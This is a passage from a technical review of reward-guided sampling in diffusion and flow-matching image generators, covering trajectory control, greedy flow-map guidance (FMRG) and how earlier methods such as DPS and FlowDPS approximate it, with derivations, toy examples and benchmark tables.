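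OC-Flow performed worse than random search in every row of the table. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it also used more time per prompt (335 seconds versus 208) and more memory (25 gigabytes versus 16).

The image comparison was uneven. Random search generated 400 images of 50 steps each, or 20,000 network calls per prompt. OC-Flow ran 15 rounds on a single image, or 750 forward calls and as many backward steps. Random search was still faster because it processed 20 images at a time. The test also reused the step size, decay and distance penalty that Wang and colleagues had chosen for editing faces with a CLIP score. A good value of $\lambda$ depends on the reward's scale, but the test used the same settings for ImageReward, which mostly falls between −2 and 2, and HPSv2, which varies by about 0.1. The distance penalty keeps the result close to the unguided image, which makes sense for editing but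 holds the reward down when generating a new image.

Better settings would probably narrow the gap, but OC-Flow would still search locally, improving the sample that one noise vector leads to. Some noise vectors are poor starting points. In the molecule experiments, *Trust-Region Noise Search* reports that OC-Flow often failed to escape an unfavorable start, and suggests that the gradients for different properties conflicted. A natural remedy is to draw a few dozen samples first and apply the control to the best one.

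### Editing an existing image

When the task is to edit a given image, the starting trajectory is computed from that image. Chang and colleagues run the model's equation backward from the source image, $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t\,b(x_t,t)$, from $t=1$ to an earlier time $T$. Running forward again from $x_T$ without control recovers the source image, apart from small numerical errors, so the energy penalty discourages departures from a path that would reproduce the source. A smaller $T$ gives the control more time to act but makes it more likely that content from the source is lost.

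From there the solver runs the forward-backward update between $T$ and 1, with a reward weight that plays the role of $\lambda$. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chang and colleagues used the last 25 of 50 sampling steps and 20 rounds, or about 500 forward calls and 500 backward steps. They compared the method with gradient ascent on the image itself and with three methods that guide the sampler during a single pass from $x_T$. They used 300 images for each of the four tasks and scored the results on the optimized reward and on measures the guidance did not use. The single-pass column in the table gives the best result among the three single-pass methods for each row.

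| Task and measure | Source | Gradient ascent | Single pass | Trajectory control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference: ImageReward (target) | 0.154 | 1.909 | 1.705 | 1.891 |
| Human preference: HPSv2 (check) | 0.239 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.253 |
| Style transfer: style difference, lower is better (target) | 12.19 | 4.87 | 5.46 | 5.02 |
| Style transfer: CLIP similarity to the style image (check) | 0.476 | 0.527 | 0.563 | 0.578 |
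| Change of class: classifier score (target) | 4.87 | 24.88 | 20.38 | 23.37 |
| Change of class: CLIP score (check) | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| Text-guided face editing: CLIP score (target) | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.326 | 0.344 |
| Text-guided face editing: ImageReward (check) | −0.240 | −0.233 | −0.110 | 0.098 |

In every task, gradient ascent had the best target score but trajectory control had the best check score. Reward hacking was clearest in the preference task, where gradient ascent raised ImageReward the most but lowered HPSv2 below its value for the unedited source. Trajectory control raised both scores. It also preserved the source better than the single-pass methods, with an LPIPS difference of 0.172 on the preference task, against 0.288 for the best of them. In a study with 42 participants, it received the highest average ratings for target match, faithfulness to the source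 and image quality (3.67, 3.60 and 3.36 out of 5).

The advantage was sometimes smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model. On the preference task, HPSv2 rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2400, although every competing method lowered it.

Image quality depends on repeating the rounds. When Chang and colleagues applied the full control after a single backward pass, the images had clear artifacts. The pushes were computed along the original path, but the first push moved the sample off that path, so the later ones no longer suited the states they acted on. Further rounds correct this mismatch and revise the early pushes based on where the sample ended. More rounds brought the edited image closer to the source instead of strengthening the edit. Single-pass methods still produced worse results when given the same amount of computation.

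An edit took 61 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 42 seconds on Stable Diffusion 3. Chang and colleagues describe this as 40% to 60% slower than guided sampling, which is true of the slowest single-pass method, but it was three to four times slower than the fastest. A user may accept a minute's wait when editing one valuable photograph, but the wait recurs for every image and every change of reward. Fine-tuning avoids this, and the method of Liu, Xiao and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same deterministic control problem to train the model's weights.

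## How does a flow map give guidance in a single pass?

Greedy guidance avoids the circularity of the optimal formula by using the endpoint that the model would reach if guidance stopped now. With $\hat x_1 = X_{t,1}(x)$ for this predicted endpoint and $J = \nabla X_{t,1}(x)$ for its Jacobian, the push that Huang and colleagues apply is

$$u_t(x) = \lambda\,J^\top\,\nabla r(\hat x_1).$$

A sampler can compute each push from the current state, without revising earlier pushes. Huang and colleagues derive the rule for these pushes both from the limit of weak guidance and from the best push over one short interval.

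### The limit of weak guidance

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for guidance has one term that depends on $\lambda$, the squared gradient $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, this term disappears and leaves a transport equation:

$$\partial_t V^0 + b\cdot\nabla V^0 = 0, \qquad V^0_1 = -r .$$

By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the rate at which $V^0$ changes along an unguided trajectory. So $V^0$ stays constant from the current state to the endpoint, where it equals minus the reward:

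$$V^0_t(x) = -r\big(X_{t,1}(x)\big).$$

The optimal control is $u = -\lambda\nabla V$, and replacing $V$ with $V^0$ gives the greedy formula. The control is zero at $\lambda = 0$, so the limit $\lambda \to 0$ determines the ratio $u/\lambda$.

To estimate the error, Huang and colleagues write the value function as $V^0 + \lambda V^1 + O(\lambda^2)$ and collect the terms of order $\lambda$. The result is

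$$V^1_t(x) = -\tfrac12\int_t^1 \big\lVert\nabla V^0_\tau\big(X_{t,\tau}(x)\big)\big\rVert^2 d\tau .$$

To first order, $-\lambda V^1$ is the amount by which later guidance will lower the cost. This saving differs from state to state, and the optimal control takes the difference into account, while greedy guidance does not. The two controls therefore differ by

$$u^*_t(x) - u_t(x) = -\lambda^2\,\nabla V^1_t(x) + O(\lambda^3).$$

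The greedy push has an error of order $\lambda^2$, but the push itself is proportional to $\lambda$, so the relative error is of order $\lambda$. Halving a small $\lambda$ therefore roughly halves the relative error, for example from 20% to 10%. The effect on the total cost is smaller, of order $\lambda^3$, because the formula for excess cost in the section on optimality conditions squares the error in the control and divides by $2\lambda$.

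The integral for $V^1$ covers only the remaining time, so the greedy rule becomes more accurate as the sample nears completion. Stopping guidance early also gives the error less time to build up.

The proof requires the gradients of the velocity and the reward to be bounded (by $M$ and $G$, in the earlier notation) and to change at a bounded rate ($K$ and $L$) on a region that contains all the relevant trajectories. Huang and colleagues also assume that the expansion in $\lambda$ exists with a uniformly small remainder, and they differentiate it term by term. This differentiation fails wherever the value function has a ridge, as it does in the earlier two-peak example once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/4. The assumption is reasonable for a smooth reward and sufficiently weak guidance, because there is then only one candidate solution and no ridge.

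The theorem gives no useful threshold for "weak enough" in an image model, because its bound on $\nabla V^1$ grows roughly as $e^{3M}$. At $M=5$ and $t=0$, the part due to the reward's curvature is about 330,000 times $GL$. The true error may be far smaller than the bound.

### The best push over a short interval

The second derivation works for any $\lambda$. Suppose that a sample is at $x$ at time $t$, and that guidance may act only for a short time $\delta$, after which the model finishes alone. A push $u$ adds $\lVert u\rVert^2\delta/(2\lambda)$ to the energy penalty. It moves the state by $u\delta$ and the endpoint by $\nabla X_{t,1}(x)\,u\,\delta$. To leading order, the total cost changes by

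$$\delta\left[\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lambda} - \big(\nabla X_{t,1}(x)^\top\nabla r(X_{t,1}(x))\big)\cdot u\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is quadratic in $u$, and the greedy push is the value of $u$ that minimizes it. The interval's length multiplies both terms, so it does not affect that value.

Huang and colleagues make the argument precise with an identity that holds for pushes of any size:

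$$X^u_{t,1}(x) = X_{t,1}(x) + \int_t^1 \nabla X_{\tau,1}(x^u_\tau)\,u_\tau\,d\tau .$$

Here $x^u_\tau$ is the guided trajectory. The guided endpoint equals the unguided endpoint plus the sum of all the pushes, each multiplied by the Jacobian of the unguided endpoint at the state where that push is applied.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the two derivations together justify using the formula beyond weak guidance. The short-interval argument doesn't fully support this, because it assumes that no guidance follows, while the sampler applies the formula again at the next step. Guidance steps that would each be optimal on their own can add up to a poor plan.

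However, greedy guidance always improves on no guidance, at least in continuous time with constant $\lambda$. The reward of the predicted endpoint rises at the rate $(\nabla X_{t,1}^\top\nabla r)\cdot u_t$, which equals $\lVert u_t\rVert^2/\lambda$ for the greedy push. Adding this up gives

$$r(x_1) - r(\bar x_1) = \frac1\lambda\int_0^1\lVert u_t\rVert^2dt ,$$

where $\bar x_1$ is the unguided sample. The energy penalty is exactly half of this gain, so the other half remains as an improvement in the objective. This holds for every $\lambda$ and every differentiable reward. It is the single-trajectory counterpart of the result for Steepest Guidance in the section on reward tilting.

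### Greedy guidance in the example with no drift

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the velocity is zero, the sample starts at 0 and the reward is $-(x-1)^2$. The predicted endpoint is always the current position, so the greedy push is $2\lambda(1-x)$. The gap between the sample and the peak shrinks exponentially:

$$x_t = 1 - e^{-2\lambda t}, \qquad x_1 = 1 - e^{-2\lambda}.$$

The control energy is $\lambda(1-e^{-4\lambda})$, and the reward is $-e^{-4\lambda}$. The total cost is therefore $(1+e^{-4\lambda})/2$, compared with $1/(1+2\lambda)$ for the optimal control.

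| λ | Endpoint, greedy | Endpoint, optimal | Energy, greedy | Energy, optimal | Cost, greedy | Cost, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.667 | 0.982 | 0.444 | 0.509 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 10.0 | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.048 |

The two costs are almost equal at $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 10$ the cost of greedy guidance is about ten times as high, although it reaches a higher reward. Its cost cannot fall below one half here, because the available gain in reward is 1 and the energy penalty cancels half of any gain.

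The optimal rule for this example, derived earlier, is $2\lambda(1-x)/(1+2\lambda(1-t))$. It differs from the greedy rule only in its denominator, which reduces the push to allow for later guidance. At $\lambda = 10$ the first greedy push is 20, while the optimal one is 0.95. The greedy sample covers 86% of the distance to the peak in the first tenth of the time and then barely moves. This leads to a large total penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the push.

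A smaller constant in the greedy rule avoids most of this loss. If the objective still has $\lambda = 10$ but the sampler computes its pushes with 1.1, the cost falls from 0.500 to 0.067, not far above the optimum of 0.048. When the objective has $\lambda = 1$, using 0.5 in the rule lowers the cost from 0.509 to about 0.35, against an optimum of 0.333. In this example, greedy guidance works well at moderate strengths if one tunes the constant instead of taking it from the objective.

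### Looking ahead in one call

The greedy idea is older than its flow-map version. *Greed is Good* (Blasingame and Liu, 2025) compares methods that optimize through an entire sampling run with greedy methods, which work step by step and take less computation. At each step, a greedy method improves the current state with one or more gradient updates, using only information available at that time, and then takes an ordinary solver step.

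The simplest version of greedy guidance predicts the finished sample with a single long Euler step, which can be inaccurate. On generating molecules with a specified polarizability, this version had an average error of 11.3, worse than the 9.5 of unguided samples. Using five Euler steps for the prediction reduced the error to 4.2. Whether greedy guidance helps can therefore depend on how accurately it predicts the finished sample.

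A flow map computes each look-ahead in one model call. Without one, an accurate look-ahead requires simulating the rest of the trajectory. A 50-step sampler that did this after every step would need 1,225 calls on top of its 50 ordinary ones, and it would have to pass gradients back through all those simulations.

Huang and colleagues build their algorithm, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), on this property. After drawing the starting noise, the program repeats four operations on a grid of times $t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_N$:

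1. Move the sample along the model's own trajectory with the flow map: $\tilde x = X_{t_k,t_{k+1}}(x_{t_k})$.
2. Predict the finished sample from there: $\hat x_1 = X_{t_{k+1},1}(\tilde x)$.
3. Compute the reward gradient at $\hat x_1$ and pass it back through the flow-map network to get $g = \nabla X_{t_{k+1},1}(\tilde x)^\top\nabla r(\hat x_1)$.
4. Push the sample: $x_{t_{k+1}} = \tilde x + \Delta t\,\lambda\,g$.

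Alternating between the model's motion and the push is called operator splitting. It helps here because the flow map can cover a large time step in one call, whereas an Euler step of the same length would miss the trajectory's curve. If guidance stops before $t=1$, one more call to the flow map finishes the sample.

The version above is FMRG-J, where J stands for Jacobian. FMRG-E omits the multiplication by the Jacobian, a choice that the next section examines.

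The learned flow map must predict accurately, and if the method uses its Jacobian, its derivatives with respect to the starting state must be accurate too. The Lagrangian distillation loss described earlier penalizes errors only in how the predicted state changes with the arrival time, so a map could predict endpoints well and still have a less accurate Jacobian.

### Several updates per step

Large steps can make the push overshoot. In the example with no drift, with $\lambda = 10$ and ten steps, each push is $0.1\times 20(1-x) = 2(1-x)$, which moves a sample from 0 to 2 and the next push moves it back to 0. After ten pushes, the sample is where it started, although the continuous-time rule would have brought it to the peak.

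FMRG can divide each push into $n_{\text{opt}}$ smaller ones and recompute the gradient between them:

$$x^{(j+1)} = x^{(j)} + \frac{\Delta t}{n_{\text{opt}}}\,\lambda\,g\big(x^{(j)}\big), \qquad j = 0,\dots,n_{\text{opt}}-1 .$$

If the same example uses five updates per step, each update closes 40% of the remaining gap and the oscillation disappears. Huang and colleagues used five updates per step when restoring photographs with FMRG-E, three when guiding FMRG-E with preference scores, and one for FMRG-J. The program can also run these updates before the first flow-map step, which amounts to optimizing the starting noise.

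As printed, the algorithm calls the flow map again for each of these updates. A restoration run with 50 steps and five updates per step would then need about 300 calls, but the reported number is 100. That number is consistent with two calls per step, one for the step itself and one for a look-ahead that all five updates share. The gradient would then account for changes in the predicted image but not for changes in how the network predicts it.

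### Using one call for two purposes

When only a few calls are available, FMRG can use the look-ahead to move the sample as well. Instead of calling the flow map a second time, the program moves a fraction $\theta$ of the way along the straight line from the current state $x$ to the predicted endpoint $\hat x_1 = X_{t_k,1}(x)$:

$$x \;\to\; (1-\theta)\,x + \theta\,\hat x_1, \qquad \theta = \frac{\Delta t}{1-t_k}.$$

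This halves the number of calls per step, from two to one. It also introduces an error, because the true trajectory is usually curved. The sample lands off its original trajectory, so the next look-ahead predicts a different endpoint.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The exact flow map from time $t$ to the end divides the state by $\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}$. A sample that starts at 1 should pass through 0.71 at $t=0.5$ and end at 1. The straight line instead keeps it at 1, and from there the flow map sends it to 1.41. Taking more steps increases the error. The endpoint approaches 2 as the number of steps grows, so unguided samples would have twice the standard deviation of the data.

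Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut would not be a valid sampler without guidance, but argue that the reward gradient pulls the trajectory back toward realistic images. This is plausible when the reward measures agreement with a real photograph, but less so for a preference score, whose gradient can lead away from realistic images. Consistent with the arithmetic above, the shortcut worked better in their tests at small budgets, where it leaves room for more guided steps, and separate calls worked better at large ones. They used the shortcut for budgets of up to 30 calls when restoring photographs with FMRG-E.

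### Choosing the starting noise

Greedy guidance follows the reward's slope at the predicted endpoint, so higher rewards elsewhere do not affect it. In the earlier example with two narrow reward peaks, the optimal control moves to one of the peaks once $\lambda$ is large enough, but greedy guidance stays at the starting point for every $\lambda$ because it has no slope to follow there.

Dandapanthula and Boffi study the same problem in a model whose samples are split equally between two groups, one on each side of zero. The reward penalizes every negative sample by the same amount, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Half of the guided samples are still negative, however large the penalty is. Drawing $n$ guided samples and keeping the best raises the chance of a correct result to $1-2^{-n}$, which is 75% for two samples and 94% for four. In 1,000 simulated trials, they measured 74%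 and 93%. They prove the result for a different guidance method, which uses a random prediction of the endpoint, and show that it also applies to FMRG.

A smooth reward is less of a problem. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump on the positive side, random-endpoint guidance shifted samples toward the correct group, and choosing the best of several shifted them further.

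FMRG therefore allows restarts, in which the program runs the whole procedure from several noise vectors and keeps the best result. Huang and colleagues report that no more than four runs are needed, even for rewards based on large neural networks.

For the preference rewards, they used a variant that takes fewer calls. The program starts three samples from different noise vectors, guides each for about half of the guided steps, and continues only with the sample whose predicted endpoint has the highest reward. If guiding one sample takes $C$ calls, this takes $3\times\tfrac{C}{2}+\tfrac{C}{2} = 2C$, compared with $3C$ for three complete runs. Comparing the samples halfway makes sense because ideal greedy guidance never lowers the predicted reward, so the halfway value is a lower bound on the final one. However, a rejected sample could still have ended with a higher reward than the selected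 one.

### From inverse temperature to step size

FMRG-J replaces $\lambda$ with the tuned constant $\eta$ and makes every push $\eta$ times as long as the model's own velocity. The direction is still justified, because among all pushes of a fixed length, the one along $g$ raises the reward most over a short interval. But the size of the push no longer depends on how much reward there is to gain. A sample already close to a peak receives as strong a push as one that scores badly, and the control energy is $\eta^2$ times the integrated squared speed of the model.

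Rescaling also makes $\eta$ easy to interpret as the ratio of the push's length to the length of the model's own step. In the GenEval tests, Huang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 3 for runs with 20 calls and to 5 for runs with 100, so during guided steps the push moved the sample three or five times as far as the model did. Successive pushes may partly cancel, and guidance stopped at $t=0.25$, but these settings are hard to call weak guidance, so the small-$\lambda$ argument gives them little support. For the vision-language reward, the ratio was 1.

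Dandapanthula and Boffi rescaled gradients to unit length in their image experiments, describing this as a standard approximation for numerical stability. They observed that it slightly weakened the guidance throughout the trajectory. Rescaling shortens gradients longer than 1 and lengthens shorter ones, so it could strengthen the guidance for another reward.

FMRG-E multiplies the unnormalized reward gradient by $\eta\,t\,(1-t_+)$, where $t_+$ is the time of the next step. The push is then strongest in the middle of generation and vanishes at both ends. The theory allows the strength to vary with time, since both the Pontryagin conditions and the greedy formula hold for a fixed schedule $\lambda_t$. But it does not favor this schedule, and Huang and colleagues say only that it works well in practice. As written, the weight also lacks the factor $\Delta t$, so doubling the number of steps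 at the same $\eta$ roughly doubles the total push. A value of $\eta$ tuned for 50 steps may therefore be too large for 100.

The rescaling in FMRG-J departs further from the control problem because it makes the strength depend on the state. In a full solution, a push would also change how heavily later pushes are penalized, which would add a term to the adjoint equation. The short-interval derivation avoids this term because it only needs the strength at the current state.

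Huang and colleagues chose $\eta$ by experiment. For photograph restoration, they tried a range of values on 50 images and tested the best one on 1,000 others. This is a sound way to set a step size, and the example with no drift suggests that tuning can recover much of what the greedy rule loses. But the resulting samples do not solve the control problem for any known $\lambda$.

The vision-language experiments also depart from the deterministic setting. Some of the guided images had small artifacts, and Huang and colleagues reduced them by adding noise late in generation. The program splits the current state into an estimated clean image $\hat x_1$ and an estimated noise vector $\hat x_0$, mixes in fresh noise $\epsilon$, and puts the state back together:

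$$\tilde x_t = (1-t)\big[(1-c)\,\hat x_0 + c\,\epsilon\big] + t\,\hat x_1 .$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of fresh noise. Huang and colleagues found that this step also made the images sharper. The mixing may contribute to this by lowering the noise level. If the two noise vectors are independent and have variance 1, their mixture has variance $(1-c)^2+c^2$, which is one half at $c=0.5$.

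## Which earlier guidance methods approximate the same rule?

Most earlier guidance methods had no flow map and estimated the finished sample from a single call to the velocity network. Huang and colleagues show that several of these methods follow from the greedy rule when this estimate replaces the flow map. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives some of the same methods as approximations to the reward tilt.

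### One Euler step in place of the flow map

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) is a widely used method for restoring damaged images. It evaluates the reward at the posterior mean, $\hat x_1(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_t = x]$, the average of the data points that could have produced the current noisy state during training. It then moves the state along the gradient of $r(\hat x_1(x))$.

For a model trained on straight lines from noise to data, the posterior mean is the result of one long Euler step. Averaging over the training lines that pass through $x$ at time $t$ gives two equations, in which $\hat x_0$ is the average noise vector:

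$$x = (1-t)\,\hat x_0 + t\,\hat x_1, \qquad b(x,t) = \hat x_1 - \hat x_0 .$$

Adding $(1-t)$ times the second equation to the first cancels $\hat x_0$ and leaves

$$\hat x_1(x) = x + (1-t)\,b(x,t).$$

The right-hand side is an Euler step from time $t$ to time 1. Its Jacobian is $I + (1-t)\nabla b$, so the DPS push is

$$u_t(x) = \lambda\,\big(I + (1-t)\nabla b(x,t)\big)^\top \nabla r(\hat x_1).$$

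This is the greedy formula with the Euler estimate in place of both the endpoint and its Jacobian.

The match is special to straight lines. On a general path $\alpha_t x_0 + \beta_t x_1$, an Euler step to the end gives

$$\big(\alpha_t + (1-t)\dot\alpha_t\big)\hat x_0 + \big(\beta_t + (1-t)\dot\beta_t\big)\hat x_1 ,$$

which equals $\hat x_1$ at all times only if $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\beta_t = t$. On the curved path $\cos(\pi t/2)\,x_0 + \sin(\pi t/2)\,x_1$, for example, an Euler step from $t=0$ lands on the starting noise plus 1.57 times the data mean, while the posterior mean is the data mean itself. A change of coordinates removes the mismatch. Dividing the state by $\alpha_t+\beta_t$ and measuring time by $\beta_t/(\alpha_t+\beta_t)$ turns the path into a straight line with the same endpoint. The interpretation therefore extends to diffusion models, for which DPS was designed, but there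 the Euler step takes place in the rescaled coordinates.

By Taylor's theorem, the true endpoint differs from the posterior mean by

$$X_{t,1}(x) - \hat x_1(x) = \int_t^1 (1-\tau)\,\ddot x_\tau\,d\tau ,$$

where $\ddot x_\tau$ is the acceleration along the unguided trajectory. The estimate is exact if the velocity stays constant from time $t$ on. For one-dimensional bell-curve data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a sample at $x=1$ gives these values:

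| Time $t$ | Posterior mean | True endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

At $t=0$ the posterior mean is the same for every starting noise, so its Jacobian is zero and DPS applies no guidance. Somewhat later, the posterior mean is a blurry average of many images, which a reward network trained on sharp images may score poorly. If the data form two separate groups, the posterior mean can lie between them, where the model never produces a sample.

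The approximation also removes the guarantee that the predicted reward never falls under greedy guidance. The posterior mean moves even along an unguided trajectory, so its reward can fall between guidance updates.

### Methods that leave out the Jacobian

DPS must backpropagate through the velocity network, which takes extra memory. Three later methods also use the posterior mean $\hat x_1$ but avoid this step by pushing the state directly along $\nabla r(\hat x_1)$. They differ mainly in how strongly they push at each time.

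FlowDPS splits the current state into its two estimates, $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_0$. It improves $\hat x_1$ by gradient steps on the reward, blends the improved version $\hat x_1^{\text{opt}}$ with the original, and puts the state back together at the next time $t_+$:

$$x_{t_+} = t_+\big[t\,\hat x_1 + (1-t)\,\hat x_1^{\text{opt}}\big] + (1-t_+)\,\hat x_0 .$$

If the reward step changes nothing, this is an ordinary Euler step of the model. Otherwise the state receives an extra push of $t_+(1-t)(\hat x_1^{\text{opt}} - \hat x_1)$. A single gradient step of size $c$ makes this $c\,t_+(1-t)\,\nabla r(\hat x_1)$. (Huang and colleagues print the term with a minus sign, which would lower the reward.)

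Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD) also improves the clean estimate and then adds the noise back, but it skips the blending, so its weight is $c\,t_+$. One version of MPGD first passes the estimate through an autoencoder to make it look more like real data. FlowChef adds the reward gradient directly to the Euler step with a constant weight.

| Method | Endpoint estimate | Jacobian | Weight of each push | When it acts |
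|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMRG-J | Flow map | Yes | $\lambda\Delta t$ | Every guided step |
| FMRG-E | Flow map | No | $\lambda\Delta t$ in theory, $\eta\,t(1-t_+)$ in the experiments | Every guided step |
| DPS | Posterior mean | Yes | Constant | Every step |
| FlowDPS | Posterior mean | No | $c\,t_+(1-t)$ | Every step |
| FlowChef | Posterior mean | No | $c$ | Every step |
| MPGD | Posterior mean, optionally through an autoencoder | No | $c\,t_+$ | Every step |
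| ReNO | One-step generator | Yes | Chosen step size | Starting noise only |
| *D-Flow* | Simulation of the whole trajectory | Yes | Chosen by the optimizer | Starting noise only |

With 50 steps and the same $c$, the weights add up to 8.8$c$ for FlowDPS, 25.5$c$ for MPGD and 50$c$ for FlowChef. Like the weight FMRG-E uses in practice, these weights lack the factor $\Delta t$, so their sum grows with the number of steps.

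In the experiments, FMRG-E used almost the same weight as FlowDPS, since $t(1-t_+)$ and $t_+(1-t)$ differ only by $\Delta t$. So comparing the two mainly tests the value of the flow map, although FMRG-E also stopped early when restoring photographs.

### Optimizing only the starting noise

ReNO and *D-Flow* choose a better starting noise and then let the model run without guidance. Both follow the gradient

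$$\nabla_{x_0}\, r\big(X_{0,1}(x_0)\big) = \nabla X_{0,1}(x_0)^\top\,\nabla r\big(X_{0,1}(x_0)\big),$$

which is the direction of the greedy push at $t=0$. ReNO approximates $X_{0,1}$ with a network trained to generate an image in one step, while *D-Flow* passes gradients back through a simulation of the full trajectory. The posterior mean would be useless here, because it does not depend on the starting noise.

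Neither method solves the control problem as stated. Changing the starting noise amounts to applying all of the control in an instant, which would take infinite control energy. The finished sample always lies on one of the model's own trajectories, but a long optimization may reach a noise vector that the Gaussian distribution would almost never produce.

These methods cannot correct the trajectory during generation, as Huang and colleagues object, but this does not limit which samples they can reach. If the velocity has bounded gradients, the flow map is invertible, so every finished sample has a starting noise that leads to it without guidance. Finding that noise is the difficult part, as the earlier molecule experiments suggest.

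### The same methods as approximations to the reward tilt

Feng and colleagues start from the tilted distribution. On straight training lines, with Gaussian noise drawn independently of the data, the exact correction to the velocity is the h-transform term from the section on reward tilting, under the memoryless schedule:

$$g_t(x) = \frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_1)} \mid x_t = x\big].$$

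The average runs over all the data points that could have produced $x$. If these points lie close together, a first-order expansion of the exponential around their mean is accurate. It gives

$$g_t(x) \approx \frac{\lambda}{1-t}\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla r(\hat x_1), \qquad \Sigma_t = \frac{(1-t)^2}{t}\,\nabla\hat x_1(x),$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the posterior covariance, the matrix that describes how those data points spread around their mean. Substituting the second formula into the first gives the DPS push with weight $\lambda(1-t)/t$. Replacing $\Sigma_t$ with a multiple of the identity gives the methods without a Jacobian.

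The approximation comes with an error bound. Let $S$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_t$, $H$ the largest curvature of $e^{\lambda r}$ and $d$ the number of dimensions. The squared error is then at most

$$\left(\frac{H\,S\,d}{e^{\lambda r(\hat x_1)}}\right)^2 (C_1 + C_2),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the sizes of the guided and unguided velocities. The bound is small late in generation, when few data points remain compatible with the state, and for rewards that vary gently. Early in generation $S$ is the spread of the whole dataset and $d$ is in the thousands, so the bound says little about an image model.

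The bell-curve example shows how DPS relates to both targets. The table lists the push at $x=0$ for the reward $-(x-1)^2$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Time $t$ | Greedy rule | DPS, constant weight | DPS, weight $(1-t)/t$ | Exact tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 (limit) | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.21 | 2.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

As $t$ nears 1, DPS approaches the greedy rule if its weight is constant, and the exact correction for the tilt if its weight is $(1-t)/t$. Near $t = 1$ these two targets differ mainly in strength, so we can't tell which one DPS approximates from its direction alone.

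The two accounts also imply different ways to improve DPS. Under the control account, DPS should improve with a more accurate endpoint, computed with more Euler steps or a flow map. Under the tilting account, there is no reason to expect this to help, because a flow map gives only one possible endpoint, which is generally not the average of them all. The improvement would instead come from averaging over more endpoints or correcting for their spread. In the example, DPS overstates the exact correction by a factor of $1 + 2\lambda s^2$, where $s^2$ is the posterior variance. The restoration method ΠGDM corrects for this spread by assuming that the compatible data points follow a bell curve of known width.

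Feng and colleagues tested such refinements on 3,000 test photographs of faces. The table gives the results for a model trained with independent noise and data. FID measures the distance between the sets of restored and real images, and lower is better.

| Task | Posterior mean, no Jacobian | Posterior mean with Jacobian | ΠGDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a patch | 7.7 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Enlarging | 31.8 | 13.9 | 10.5 |
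| Deblurring | 16.1 | 16.9 | 12.6 |

ΠGDM had a lower FID than plain Jacobian guidance on all three tasks, which supports the claim that posterior variance is an important source of error. Averaging over many randomly drawn data points, which becomes exact as their number grows, failed on images, with a PSNR (a measure of pixel accuracy) of about 9 to 10 decibels, compared with 23 to 28 for the other methods. On simulated robot-planning tasks, where the data have far fewer dimensions, this averaging method had the best average score.

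Huang and colleagues reply that their derivation is more direct, because it replaces one endpoint with another and assumes nothing about posterior variance. That is correct as algebra, but it leaves open how close DPS comes to the greedy rule. In the bell-curve example, the gap between the true endpoint and the posterior mean is

$$\frac{s^2\,x}{t + \sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}} ,$$

so it too is small only when the posterior variance is small. The tilting account is more informative about the error of DPS and about how its strength should vary with time. The control account explains why a sharper endpoint can improve guidance, and it also covers the methods that optimize the starting noise.

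### Does the Jacobian keep samples realistic?

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays. Researchers often idealize them as lying on a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. A reward gradient can point off this surface, for example toward a faint pattern that raises a preference score but doesn't appear in real images.

Huang and colleagues argue that the endpoint Jacobian removes the components of the reward gradient perpendicular to the surface. If the flow map sends every state to a point on the surface, a small change in the current state moves the endpoint along the surface, so every column of $J = \nabla X_{t,1}(x)$ is tangent to it. Multiplying the reward gradient by $J^\top$ takes the gradient's inner product with each column, so the perpendicular components contribute nothing.

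The proof is correct, but it assumes that all samples end on a surface of zero thickness, which conflicts with the error bound for weak guidance (small $\lambda$). That bound requires the velocity's gradient to stay below a constant $M$, so the Jacobian cannot shrink any direction by more than a factor of $e^{-M(1-t)}$ and removes no component completely. To bring all samples onto such a surface, the velocity's gradient must grow like $1/(1-t)$ near the end. The short-interval derivation of the greedy rule can still hold in this case if the flow map is differentiable, but the error bound no longer applies.

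Real data may lie near a surface instead of exactly on it. For example, Gaussian data might have a standard deviation of 1 along the surface and 0.01 across it. At $t=0.5$, the Jacobian multiplies the reward gradient by 1.41 along the surface and by 0.02 across it, so it suppresses the unwanted component about 70-fold. At $t=0.99$, the factors are 1.01 and 0.71, so most of this suppression is gone. The velocity's gradient reaches about 50 in this example, so the factor $e^{3M}$ in the bound for weak guidance is about $10^{65}$, and the bound, though it still holds, is too loose to be useful.

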